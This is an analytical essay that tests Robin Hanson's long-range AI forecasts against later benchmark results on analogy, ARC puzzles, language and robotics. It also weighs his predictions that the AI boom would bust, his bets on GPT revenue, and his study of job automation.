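The program that impressed Hanson in August 2012 compared each short video with 48 kinds of action, picked the three most likely and wrote a sentence for each. *Video In Sentences Out* (2012) reports results for 749 videos and 2,247 sentences. Judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true and 7.9% salient. If a man falls off a ladder, for example, "a man is near a ladder" is true but not salient. The sentences for the program's first choices were true 25.5% of the time, no better than the rest, and for about half the videos all three sentences were false.

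By 2025 video systems were making different mistakes. *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (2025) reports a check of more than 200 videos and the descriptions several systems wrote for them. Two systems wrote one short sentence per video, usually a trivially true one. A third wrote much richer descriptions but made up a lot of the detail.

The same study compared ways of scoring descriptions automatically. A jury of vision-language models, AI systems that take in both images and text, came closest to people's preferences. *GTASA* (2026) uses such a jury, made up of leading models. Each model processes the video and scores every description from 0 to 100 for accuracy and richness, without being told which system wrote it.

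In 2012 researchers needed people to judge whether a sentence matched a video, and now they sometimes use machines. Agreement with human preferences isn't the same measure as the share of true sentences, so no recent figure is directly comparable with the 26.7%. But Hanson's estimate of 5–10% progress every twenty years implied at most another 7% of the distance by 2026. If we read that very literally, as seven percentage points, about 34% of the program's sentences would now be true, and a system that was wrong about two sentences in three would be useless as a judge.

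### What the old pace implied

The table extends some of the other answers in the poll in a straight line, as Hanson did.

| Field | Expert | Further progress by October 2026 | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 3.5% | 2392 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 13% | 2093 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 5% | 2196 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 2.5% | 2396 |
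| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 0.7% | After 3990 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Less than 0.7% | After 3990 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.3% | After 5990 |

Probably in 2022, one of Hanson's critics reviewed the oldest answers in an online discussion and concluded that the method was making terrible predictions in many fields. The critic was mostly right about the pace but too quick to declare some fields finished.

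### Letter strings

Mitchell's field has the best evidence, much of it from her own experiments. As a student she wrote Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should iijjkk change to?" A good answer is iijjll, which treats each pair of letters as a unit.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who studied in the same laboratory, recalls in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, that Copycat took years to write. He reports that Mitchell later gave the puzzles to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that it did reasonably well without special training for the task, though not as well as Copycat.

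Hanson's critic tried ten of these puzzles on a later OpenAI model, which got nine right. He concluded that machines had more or less solved them. But ten is a small sample, and the model could have learned from published examples during training.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested this second possibility. It builds on a 2023 study by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, in which GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most kinds of letter-string puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet by shuffling between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. In one alphabet, b and u swap places, so "a u c d" is four consecutive letters.

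On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the usual one. The GPT models did much worse, especially with symbols. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, had already found a similar drop for GPT-3.

Lewis and Mitchell ran the same kind of test on grids of digits with one entry missing. GPT-4 beat people on the original grids, where the missing entry was always in the bottom right corner, but fell far behind them when it could be anywhere.

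| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Letter strings with three added complications | 26% | 20% |
| Digit grids, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, gap in any position | 77% | 48% |
| Digit grids, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

"Human level" can be quite a low standard. People failed about three quarters of the hardest letter-string problems, and GPT-4 did only a little worse.

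In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find the right letter in a list and count from there, and language models were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people on 120 of these puzzles. It usually explained its correct answers accurately, and 46% of its mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the mistakes people made in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment.

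The counting explanation is only partly convincing. Lewis and Mitchell had asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and the models usually could. That ability should have been enough for some of the simplest puzzles. Webb and colleagues also told GPT-4 to give only its answer when it had no code, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first, so the reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Still, GPT-4 solved many puzzles that it is very unlikely to have seen before, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain all of its success.

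*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes another test, in which Musker and colleagues combined letter strings with the meanings of words. Smaller models did much worse than people, so the team concentrated on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B. This was only one experiment, and the survey calls for tests on a wider range of puzzles.

### Grid puzzles and reliable rules

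Mitchell's more recent experiments use puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The best-known set of these puzzles is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly ARC scores rose. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a hidden set. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a different hidden set. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

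Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, tested o3 on 480 simpler puzzles from a related set called ConceptARC. It solved 77% of them, and people solved 73%. They also asked for the rule behind each answer, because a solver can produce the right grid using the wrong rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. That rule happened to work on the examples but failed on the new grid.

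About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. This is good evidence that accuracy alone overstates how much o3 understood, but the true gap could be smaller because the team couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct answers. It seems unlikely that all of those rules were flawed, but if they were, people's total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

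People had also seen the puzzles as pictures, while o3 had received them as grids of numbers. When given pictures, o3 solved only 6% of the puzzles. When it could also run code, it solved 29% and stated the intended rule for 40%, so it sometimes found the rule but failed to produce the right grid.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models a harder examination. The five, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for between 63% and 89% of 400 published ARC puzzles. Each model then had to use the same rule in five other ways:

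- write a program that carries it out
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one

The models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, and on 1–8% of the 50 new puzzles the team made by hand.

These results look worse than they are, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. If a solver passes each test 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). By the same calculation, a score of 8% on the new puzzles corresponds to passing each test about 60% of the time. The results also can't be properly compared with human performance, because the team didn't record how people do on all five tests. It kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid. Most of the models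 ran with little time to reason, and developers have released stronger ones since.

The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 published puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both. The models also often wrote down a rule correctly and then contradicted it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency more directly, with 1,600 new puzzles and ten test grids for each. The best model tested got 63% of the grids right, but each model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The study left out closed commercial models, so its results don't show what the strongest systems can do.

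Ten out of ten is a demanding standard, but it is closer to what an employer needs, since someone who sorts invoices correctly on Monday and uses a different rule on Tuesday isn't much help, even if her average is good. The best model was more consistent than it would have been if its mistakes had been spread at random. In that case, 63% accuracy would have produced ten correct grids in a row only about 1% of the time. The model seems to apply some rules dependably and others hardly at all. Its accuracy was 83% on puzzles about finding the centre of something and 33% on counting puzzles.

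Scores also vary a lot between tests of analogy. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), leading models answered 83–91% of analogy questions correctly. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, 2025) tested two models on puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver completes a grid of shapes. OpenAI's o3-mini got 87% on the standard version but only 17% when the rules were longer, the values covered a wider range and the description of the shapes was uncertain. DeepSeek R1 fell from 81% to 23%. A specialised program that combines neural networks with explicit rules fell only from 99% to 88%, so the harder puzzles were solvable.

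Mitchell's 5% estimate implied that her field would cover another 3.5% of the distance to human-level ability by 2026. In 2012, a program that made analogies typically took years of work on one kind of puzzle. General models now match people on several kinds, though they often fail when the format changes. That progress is surely much more than 3.5% of the distance, even if one accepts all of Mitchell's criticisms.

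If the field has come only 25% of the way to human level, a strict estimate, then it has covered 20% of the distance in the fourteen years since Mitchell's answer, almost six times the old pace. At the new pace, the rest would take about fifty years. With a more generous estimate of 60%, it would take about ten. Mitchell's experiments are a good reason to prefer the strict estimate, but both imply a date centuries before 2392.

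### Language and question answering

Cardie gave the highest percentage in the poll, 20% in twenty years, which implied that language processing would be about a third of the way to human level by now. Kautz's answer implied about 15%, but that figure assumes steady progress, and he had noticed progress speeding up since about 2011.

By 2020 researchers had already changed how they built these systems. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, explained in Zimmermann and colleagues' collection that GPT-3 could learn a new task from an instruction and a few examples. Earlier programs usually needed separate training for each task. After seeing a single example, GPT-3 matched or beat the best specialised systems on a large set of trivia questions. But Askell wrote that it was still far from human level on most tasks and struggled to judge whether one statement follows from another.

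Later models are much better at that sort of problem. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, the leading systems got 73–78% of deduction questions and 79–81% of all logic questions right. These are different questions from the ones GPT-3 struggled with, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

Norvig's answer is harder to check because he gave no percentage. According to Hanson, he said in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had become usable, and that machines had far surpassed people at finding all the pages relevant to a search. He thought machines still had far to go on deeper question answering. That was a sensible description of 2014, but it implied no particular pace of progress, so later advances can't contradict it.

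The change since then is most obvious in question answering. In 2014 a search engine could find a page about tenancy law, but a tenant had to read it and work out whether her landlord could keep the deposit. A language model will try to work that out for her, and will draft a letter to the landlord if she asks. It may get the law wrong, and she may not be able to tell.

Hanson's critic exaggerated in claiming that it was becoming difficult even to name a language task on which models were worse than people. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports experiments with nine leading language models and 100 people, using questions that sound like famous riddles but have plain, literal answers. One such question, though not from the study, would be the old riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be the injured boy's mother, changed to state at the start that the surgeon is his father. Models were apparently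 more likely than people to look for a clever answer where a literal one would do, and they made more reasoning mistakes.

The weakness that makes systems fail trick questions could also matter in ordinary work. An insurance claim may look like many others except for one sentence that changes the outcome, and a system that responds to the familiar pattern will get it wrong. High average scores don't rule this out, because unusual cases make up a small part of most tests.

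Even so, the pace Cardie estimated was almost certainly too slow. In the early 1990s, where her estimate starts, language researchers wrote separate programs for tasks such as translation and summarising. One model now does all of these well enough for many people to use it at work, which is very hard to describe as a move from 20% to 33% of the way.

### Can machines explain themselves?

Husfeldt's estimate for explanations people can understand, less than 0.5%, was the lowest in the poll.

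Language models now give readable reasons for almost anything, and these often describe the answer accurately. Beger and colleagues found that the rule a model gave in the ConceptARC experiment matched the grid it produced in more than 90% of the cases they examined. People could read those rules and say what was wrong with them, which is a large part of the purpose of an explanation. So the implied progress of less than 0.3% since 2017 looks far too low.

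But an explanation can be clear and fit the answer without being the reason for it. A bank's system might attribute a loan refusal to the customer's income when her postcode made the difference. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated rule may not reflect how it solved the puzzle. The contradictions in *PotARCin* are also a concern, because if a model states a rule correctly and then breaks it, nobody can use that explanation to predict what it will do next. If Husfeldt meant explanations that people can both understand and rely on, machines may still be far from providing them.

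### Fields that changed their subject

Timothy Meese's estimate of 5% for the early stages of human vision is difficult to score because it isn't clear what progress in that field would mean. The critic replied that machines were close to human level at this, or past it, but wondered whether Meese had meant something else. He probably had, since he studies how people see, and a camera could recognise faces perfectly without explaining that. The critic was too optimistic even about machine vision, since the models in Beger and colleagues' study often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture.

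Murray Shanahan's 10% was for knowledge representation, which the critic skipped. In the 1990s this field largely meant finding ways to write down facts so that a program could reason with them. Language models develop their own internal representations during training. Mondorf and colleagues found that several models represented puzzles with similar operations, such as moving or recolouring an object, in similar ways, although nobody had written those categories down for them.

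A researcher could reasonably say that the old project has advanced only a little since 2012 and now matters much less. Hanson's method can't account for this because it assumes that every field has to be completed. A field still counts as centuries from completion even if other researchers have found a way around it.

### Tutors and robots

In 2013, Hall estimated progress in computer-assisted training at less than 1%. The critic didn't know how to measure progress over the following decade, but suspected that any reasonable measure would show much more than 5%.

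The best way to compare AI and human tutors would be a randomised trial that gives some students an AI tutor and others a human one, then tests both groups without help. A trial that compares the AI tutor with a textbook can show that it is useful, but gives little evidence of how close it is to a good teacher. Marks that students get while they can still use the AI are worse evidence, since they may reflect the AI's abilities rather than what the students have learned. A human tutor also has to notice when a student has stopped trying and get them to start again. A program that can discuss a student's mistake in ordinary language is a big advance on the software of 2013, but that doesn't by itself show how much of a tutor's job it can do.

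The low estimates still look most reasonable in robotics. Dollar said in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level. The critic admitted that progress was hard to measure, but thought it very hard to argue that the field had advanced less than 10% since then. He guessed that robots might be roughly at human level in simulation.

Simulation leaves out much of the difficulty of handling real objects. A simulated cup has a known shape and weight, while a real one may be wet, chipped or wedged behind a saucepan. Success with text isn't much evidence that a model can control a robot either. o3 scored lower when it was given the same puzzles as pictures, which shows that an ability can depend heavily on the form of the input, and a robot has to see, touch and move at the same time. Chalmers expected language models to have limits involving perception and action,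 though he thought connecting them to other systems might overcome those limits.

Reliability matters even more in physical work than in writing, because proofreading can't undo a mistake like a broken plate. A robot that handles 99% of dishes correctly has only a 37% chance of putting away 100 of them without a mistake.

So it is quite plausible that Dollar was right about how far robotic hands had to go. But he also told Hanson that progress was speeding up, which the straight line in the table leaves out. Suppose grasping had covered 1% of the distance to human level by 2014, at an average of 0.05% a year, and the pace then doubled every five years. It would have covered less than 2% more by October 2026, and robots would still be far clumsier than people. Yet they would reach human level in about 2055, nearly two thousand years earlier than on the straight line.

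## Did the AI boom bust, as he said it would in 2016?

A technology can be far from human ability and still earn a lot of money, so Hanson's forecasts about the AI business need to be tested separately. He made the main one in *This AI boom will also bust*, published in December 2016, when many firms were rushing to try deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

Hanson asked readers to imagine an innovation in pipes. If it made every kind of pipe cheaper, the gains might be as large as everything people spend on pipes, because most of the value of pipes is in small uses. If it improved only the very largest pipes, it would produce dramatic demonstrations and a lot of press coverage, but it couldn't add much to the total value. He thought deep learning was like an innovation for the largest pipes, because it did best with a lot of data and needed skilled specialists, and so suited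 only the biggest prediction problems.

He had made the same point in his most viral tweet so far, citing an unnamed computer scientist's view that most firms that think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is a simple statistical method that fits a straight line to data. A bakery could use it to predict tomorrow's bread sales from the temperature. A neural network might predict slightly better, but if the bakery's records count some sales twice, correcting them will probably help more.

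Hanson also expected firms to choose badly because managers who didn't understand the new methods pushed their staff to use them, and the staff went along partly to look skilled. He expected this overuse on small problems to lose money on average. He thought the losses might outweigh the gains from a few big successes, but declined to predict whether they would.

Hanson based this mostly on what he had heard from people in the business, and it was probably a fair description of ordinary firms in 2016. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader who had spent the summer working on neural networks reported the same experience. Almost all the work had gone into getting good training data, and with good data the previous method did just as well and ran faster.

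The pipe comparison stopped applying when companies began to sell access to language models. In 2016, a firm that wanted a neural network usually had to collect its own data and hire people to train it, which made sense only for a large problem. The developer of a language model does this expensive work once and then sells access to anyone, including people who only want help with one letter. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 3 million paying business users by June.

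Another reader on LessWrong had asked whether the boom would bust or whether more general systems, which needed less data and supervision, would replace the methods of 2016. The second possibility was closer to what happened. Language models need far more data in total, but each customer needs to supply very little.

### What did he mean by a bust?

Hanson never gave a date for "soon" or defined a bust. He could have meant that firms would stop using neural networks where simpler methods work, or that investors would lose interest and funding would collapse. The word "also" in his title suggests a collapse like the ones that ended earlier AI booms.

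His readers weren't sure either. In *Another AI Winter*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter thought a company cutting 20% of its staff to concentrate on research was probably not what "Robin had in mind". Another replied that a bust would look just like this, because a boom consists largely of attempts to apply the latest method everywhere, most of which don't make much money.

Hanson was clearer about what would count against him. If deep learning were about to transform the economy, he wrote, the prediction industry would quickly grow vastly larger. Firms would have an "awe-inspiring" rate of success with the new methods and earn huge new revenues from a very wide range of uses. He later added a sentence, missing from the copy of his essay reposted on the website TechSpot, saying that share prices in the field would also have risen far more than they had.

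"Soon" normally means within a few years. Even if we allow him ten, which is generous, the time runs out in December 2026.

### The bet on GPT revenue

His bet that the GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025 is much easier to judge. Metaculus opened its question on 22 August 2020, about two months after OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 to outside developers, and resolved it against him. It isn't clear who took the other side, what the odds and stakes were, or whether Hanson has publicly conceded. Yudkowsky is an obvious candidate because he was reportedly willing to make a slightly different bet, that services like GPT would earn $1 billion in 2025.

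OpenAI usually reports a run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled to a full year. Sherwood News (2026) covers the company's own figures in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The forecasting-site question *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?* quotes earlier press reports. The two latest figures come from The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, and Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

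| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 billion | Press reports |
| 2023 | $2 billion | OpenAI |
| 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | The Business Times |
| September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, through Axios |

The last figure is doubtful. It implies revenue grew by as much as three quarters in under seven weeks, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. The two reported figures may cover different things. Hanson's bet doesn't depend on which figure is right, because it was about revenue before 2025.

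If the run rate rose steadily from $2 billion to $6 billion during 2024, customers paid OpenAI about $4 billion that year. Some of that was for products other than GPT models, such as image generators, but Hanson would have won only if those products brought in three quarters of the revenue. If the press reports are right, OpenAI's total revenue passed $1 billion by about April 2024, even counting only what it earned from August 2023 onward.

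Hanson's bet was reasonable when he made it. Scott Alexander wrote in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) that forecasters were "pretty split" on the question, and that $1 billion seemed a sensible point to be 50-50. By the time the question closed, the 360 forecasters had lowered Hanson's chance of winning to 0.1%.

Losing a bet that others thought was about even shouldn't damage a forecaster's reputation much. If Hanson thought he had an 80% chance of winning, for example, he gave the actual outcome 20% while the other forecasters gave it about 50%, so the result favours them by a factor of 2.5. The size of the miss is more damaging. GPT models probably earned several times the bet's limit in the last year alone, which should have been very surprising to someone who expected deep learning to have only a few large uses.

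OpenAI's rival Anthropic also has large new revenues. A comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a post about another wager, put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $1 billion in January 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that it had topped $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

Together the two companies have a run rate of between $105 billion and $135 billion, or about 0.1% of the world economy. Hanson was wrong that the boom would soon bust, but AI companies' revenue is still far below the "substantial fraction" of world income that he said they would collect if they were automating half of all jobs.

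### The bets he won

Hanson did better with some earlier bets. In late 2014 Elon Musk warned that AI might do something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most, and many people were predicting a wave of automation. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that if software were about to take over many more jobs, people would buy much more software and more computers to run it. He offered long odds against such a rise showing up in American statistics by 2025.

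| What Hanson bet would not happen by 2025 | Latest figure he had | Odds he gave | Who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware rises above 5% of the US economy | 1.56% | 20 to 1 | A Twitter user, for $50 |
| Labour's share of US income falls below 40% | 58% | 12 to 1 | Chris Hallquist, with $100 against $1,200 |
| More than 15% of US college majors are in computing or engineering | 7.9% | 8 to 1 | Nobody known |
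| More than 200,000 US students major in computer science | 43,000 | 10 to 1 | Nobody known |

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note to the post saying that he had won, but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". He was evidently referring to the bet on labour's share of income, the share paid to workers. He almost certainly did win, because for him to lose, labour's share would have had to fall by another 18 percentage points in about ten years. That is three times as much as it fell in the decade before the bet, and Hanson already considered that earlier fall a clear break from the trend.

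He very probably won the hardware bet too. Hardware's share of the economy had been falling since 1997 and would have had to more than triple for him to lose. Even current spending on data centres might not be enough. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported planned spending equal to a little over 2% of the roughly $31 trillion American economy. If the companies spent all of it on American hardware, adding it to the old share of 1.56% would still give a total under 4%.

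The student bets were probably safe for Hanson too, if anyone had taken them. For him to lose, the number of computer science majors would have had to grow almost fivefold in fifteen years, and it had fallen between 2003 and 2010.

Hanson deserves credit for these bets, because some people did expect mass automation within ten years. But they are weaker evidence for his general view than the GPT bet is against it. At 12 to 1, he would make money on average as long as his chance of losing was below 1 in 13. Even someone who expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could have taken his side of all four. Informed people disagreed about GPT revenue, so the outcome of that bet could distinguish between their views.

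### Is the boom a bubble?

A defender of the 2016 essay might say the bust is merely late. AI companies have large revenues but also enormous costs. Fortune reports that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. If its revenue was about $4 billion, it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

The finances looked a little better by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December, while GPT-5 was its main model. Running the models for paid and free users cost about $4 billion and staff cost about $1 billion, which left only about $1 billion for everything else.

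Spending on data centres is much larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If the equipment lasts five years, that spending works out to $145 billion a year, which is more than the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic even on the highest estimate. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also use data centres for advertising, ordinary cloud computing and their own AI products. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't spend all their revenue on computing. The investment seems to make sense only if AI revenue keeps growing quickly for several more years.

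That is a real risk, and some people think the market has misjudged it. *Is the AI Industry in a Bubble?*, a collection of arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the software company Salesforce, whose shares had their biggest one-day fall since the mid-2000s after it reported that heavy spending on AI had done little for its revenue. This shows that spending on AI doesn't always pay, as Hanson warned in 2016, but one company's results are weak evidence about the whole industry.

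The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* argues more broadly from share prices, using the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years. In November 2025, the ratio was in its sixth period above 30. The American stock market lost 49% of its peak value after the dot-com bubble, and between 20% and 33% after each of the next three such periods.

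This is a good reason to think American shares are expensive, but a poor guide to when they will fall. One of those periods ended in February 2020, when the pandemic caused the crash. The ratio also covers all kinds of companies, so it can't show how much of the high price is due to AI.

Rapid revenue growth doesn't rule out a bubble. As a comment in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out, the growth so far fits several explanations, including an investment bubble and useful but narrow products that won't lead to human-level AI soon. Customers can get good value from a service while investors pay too much for the company that sells it.

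### Would a later crash prove him right?

A crash in 2027 or 2028 would come more than a decade after Hanson wrote that one must come soon. If there is a 10% chance of a crash each year, the chance of at least one is 65% over ten years and 88% over twenty. Anyone who predicts a crash without giving a date will therefore probably be right eventually, even if they understand little about the technology.

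*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* is a more useful forecast, with a deadline at the end of 2026, stakes of $5,000 against $25,000, and agreed revenue thresholds for OpenAI and Anthropic. By early 2026 both companies seemed to have passed their thresholds, and the person betting against a crash asked for payment.

The cause of a crash would matter too. Suppose someone had predicted in 1996 that the internet boom would bust because few people had any use for the internet. They would have been right about the crash in share prices that began in 2000, but wrong about how useful the internet was. Similarly, if AI companies went bankrupt because they had built too many data centres for a product that hundreds of millions of people use, that would do little to support Hanson's claim that deep learning only suits a few very large problems.

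His claim would look much better if customers left as well as investors, for example because most firms found that simpler, cheaper software did the same work. But a huge number of customers would have to leave. If OpenAI's revenue fell 90% from the lower of the two 2026 figures, it would still be about $4 billion a year, four times the total Hanson bet the GPT models would earn before 2025.

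## Has automation been as slow as he said?

Customers can spend billions of dollars on AI without employers needing many fewer workers, so Hanson's forecast of slow, steady automation needs a separate test. By 2019, people had been announcing an automation revolution for at least six years. In a Democratic presidential debate that October, the moderator cited an estimate that machines could take about a quarter of American jobs within ten years, and six of the twelve candidates discussed it. Hanson and Keller Scholl, of the Pardee RAND Graduate School, tested whether such a revolution had begun.

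### Twenty years of job ratings

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) analyzes 1,505 expert ratings of how automated 832 jobs were between 1999 and 2019. The ratings come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Scholl and Hanson looked for predictors of these ratings among pay, the number of workers, 251 other features of each job, and two measures that other researchers had designed to show which jobs would be automated next. *Economics Letters* published a shorter version in 2020.

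Pay, employment and the two vulnerability measures explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings. The best 25 job features explained about 55%, and adding the other measures explained little more. According to Hanson's post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how repetitive the work is. A worker on a bottling line would score high on both. The most automated jobs were mostly ones that suit ordinary machinery.

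Scholl and Hanson found that the best predictors of how automated a job is stayed the same for twenty years. If deep learning had begun to take over new kinds of work, other features should have started to matter, such as whether a job involves reading scans or answering routine letters. Jobs that became more automated didn't tend to gain or lose pay or workers. In an earlier post, *Automation*, Hanson wrote that only one of the six terms they tested was statistically significant, and that it suggested employment rises with automation.

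Pay and employment also tended to rise or fall together, which suggests that changes in employers' demand mattered more than changes in the supply of workers. When many new graduates enter a trade, employment rises but pay usually falls.

All this counts against the claim that a revolution was already under way in 2019. But Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers "have little to fear if such a revolution does come". Their data can't support that conclusion, because it covers twenty years of mostly old-fashioned automation, and a revolution would by definition be different.

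### How much could the ratings miss?

The average job had fewer than two ratings in twenty years, or about one every eleven years. That is enough to compare bottling with social work, but it makes changes within a job very hard to measure. If V is the variance of the true changes in automation and E is the variance of the random error in one rating, a real link with pay will appear in the data at only

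V / (V + 2E)

of its true size. The error counts twice because a change is the difference between two ratings. For illustration, suppose true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so V is 0.09, and E is 0.2. The link will then appear at 18% of its true size. If a one-point rise in automation really cut pay by 10%, the data would suggest a cut of less than 2%, which could easily pass for no effect.

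The raters' standards may also have changed. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet might have called her job highly automated in 1999, but by 2019 she would have taken the spreadsheet for granted. Hanson acknowledged in *Automation* that if standards did change, automation may have increased greatly. One reason to suspect they did is that changes in other job features predicted a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation, but the average rating showed no significant change.

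If everyone's standards for what counts as automated rose at the same rate, the ratings wouldn't show the overall pace of automation, but they would still show which jobs were more automated than others. So the finding that the predictors stayed the same is more reliable than the finding that automation didn't speed up.

Other economists have found effects that Scholl and Hanson didn't. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, studied how minimum wage increases affected low-wage jobs. A higher minimum wage gives a café a reason to replace its cashier with a touchscreen, so the jobs that disappear afterwards show where machines can substitute for people. They found that automation accelerated after the financial crisis and spread to a wider range of routine work, both mental and manual. They also found that demand rose for jobs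 dealing with people.

*The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) covers a longer period, from 1980 to 2010, and reports a significant link between exposure to robots or software and changes in wages or employment, even after accounting for the workforce becoming better educated. Hanson had allowed for such results, writing that there might be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots. His study is therefore best read as evidence about the average job, and it doesn't show that automation was harmless to workers in particular jobs, such as cashiers.

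The original data end before GPT-3. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, relaying Scholl's report that five more years of data didn't change the results much. This is weak evidence about language models, because if ratings were still added at the old pace of about 75 a year, only about 150 would date from 2023 or 2024, spread over more than 800 jobs.

The ratings also combine AI with every other kind of automation. When Hanson suggested tracking the ratings to gauge AI progress, he told AI Impacts in 2019 that most automation has nothing to do with AI research and that someone would need to find a way to separate AI from the rest.

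*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closer to doing that. It uses the same government database, but matches it with "skills", files of instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a particular kind of task. The researchers collected 3.8 million of these files from public code repositories in July 2026 and compared them with nearly 18,000 tasks in 748 occupations. Most of the files came from technically sophisticated early adopters, but they covered almost the full range of occupations, a much wider range than Hanson's list of machine-paced jobs would suggest. However, a skill file only shows that somebody wanted an AI to do a task. The AI may have done it badly, or the person may have been experimenting at home.

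### What he said as language models arrived

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Hanson said that bursts of excitement about AI come roughly every thirty years, and that the latest was towards its tail end, or "after the peak at least". The episode came out on 24 November 2022, according to George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*. OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later.

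He argued that if people have wrongly expected a breakthrough five times, the chance that they are right this time is perhaps no more than one in five. A standard rule, which adds one imaginary success and one failure to the record, gives one in seven. Neither is a small chance for something so important. The calculation also treats the five predictions as equally good, although computers were far more capable in 2022 than in 1965.

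Hanson then described the signs that would persuade him a break from the trend was coming. Investors would bid up the prices of the most suitable computers and of the companies likely to own the new software, and those companies' workers would earn higher wages. He thought share prices in the 2010s had moved less than in the dot-com boom. The most direct sign would be customers paying for systems like GPT-3. He mentioned a bet on GPT revenue, which he had made with Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason, and not with Yudkowsky.

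Customers have since paid far more than Hanson expected, so by his most direct test he should have become less confident that the old trend would continue. He added that even $1 billion would be a tiny part of the world economy. He suggested watching for the point when computers and software bring in as much income as human workers do, which would mark a truly important transition.

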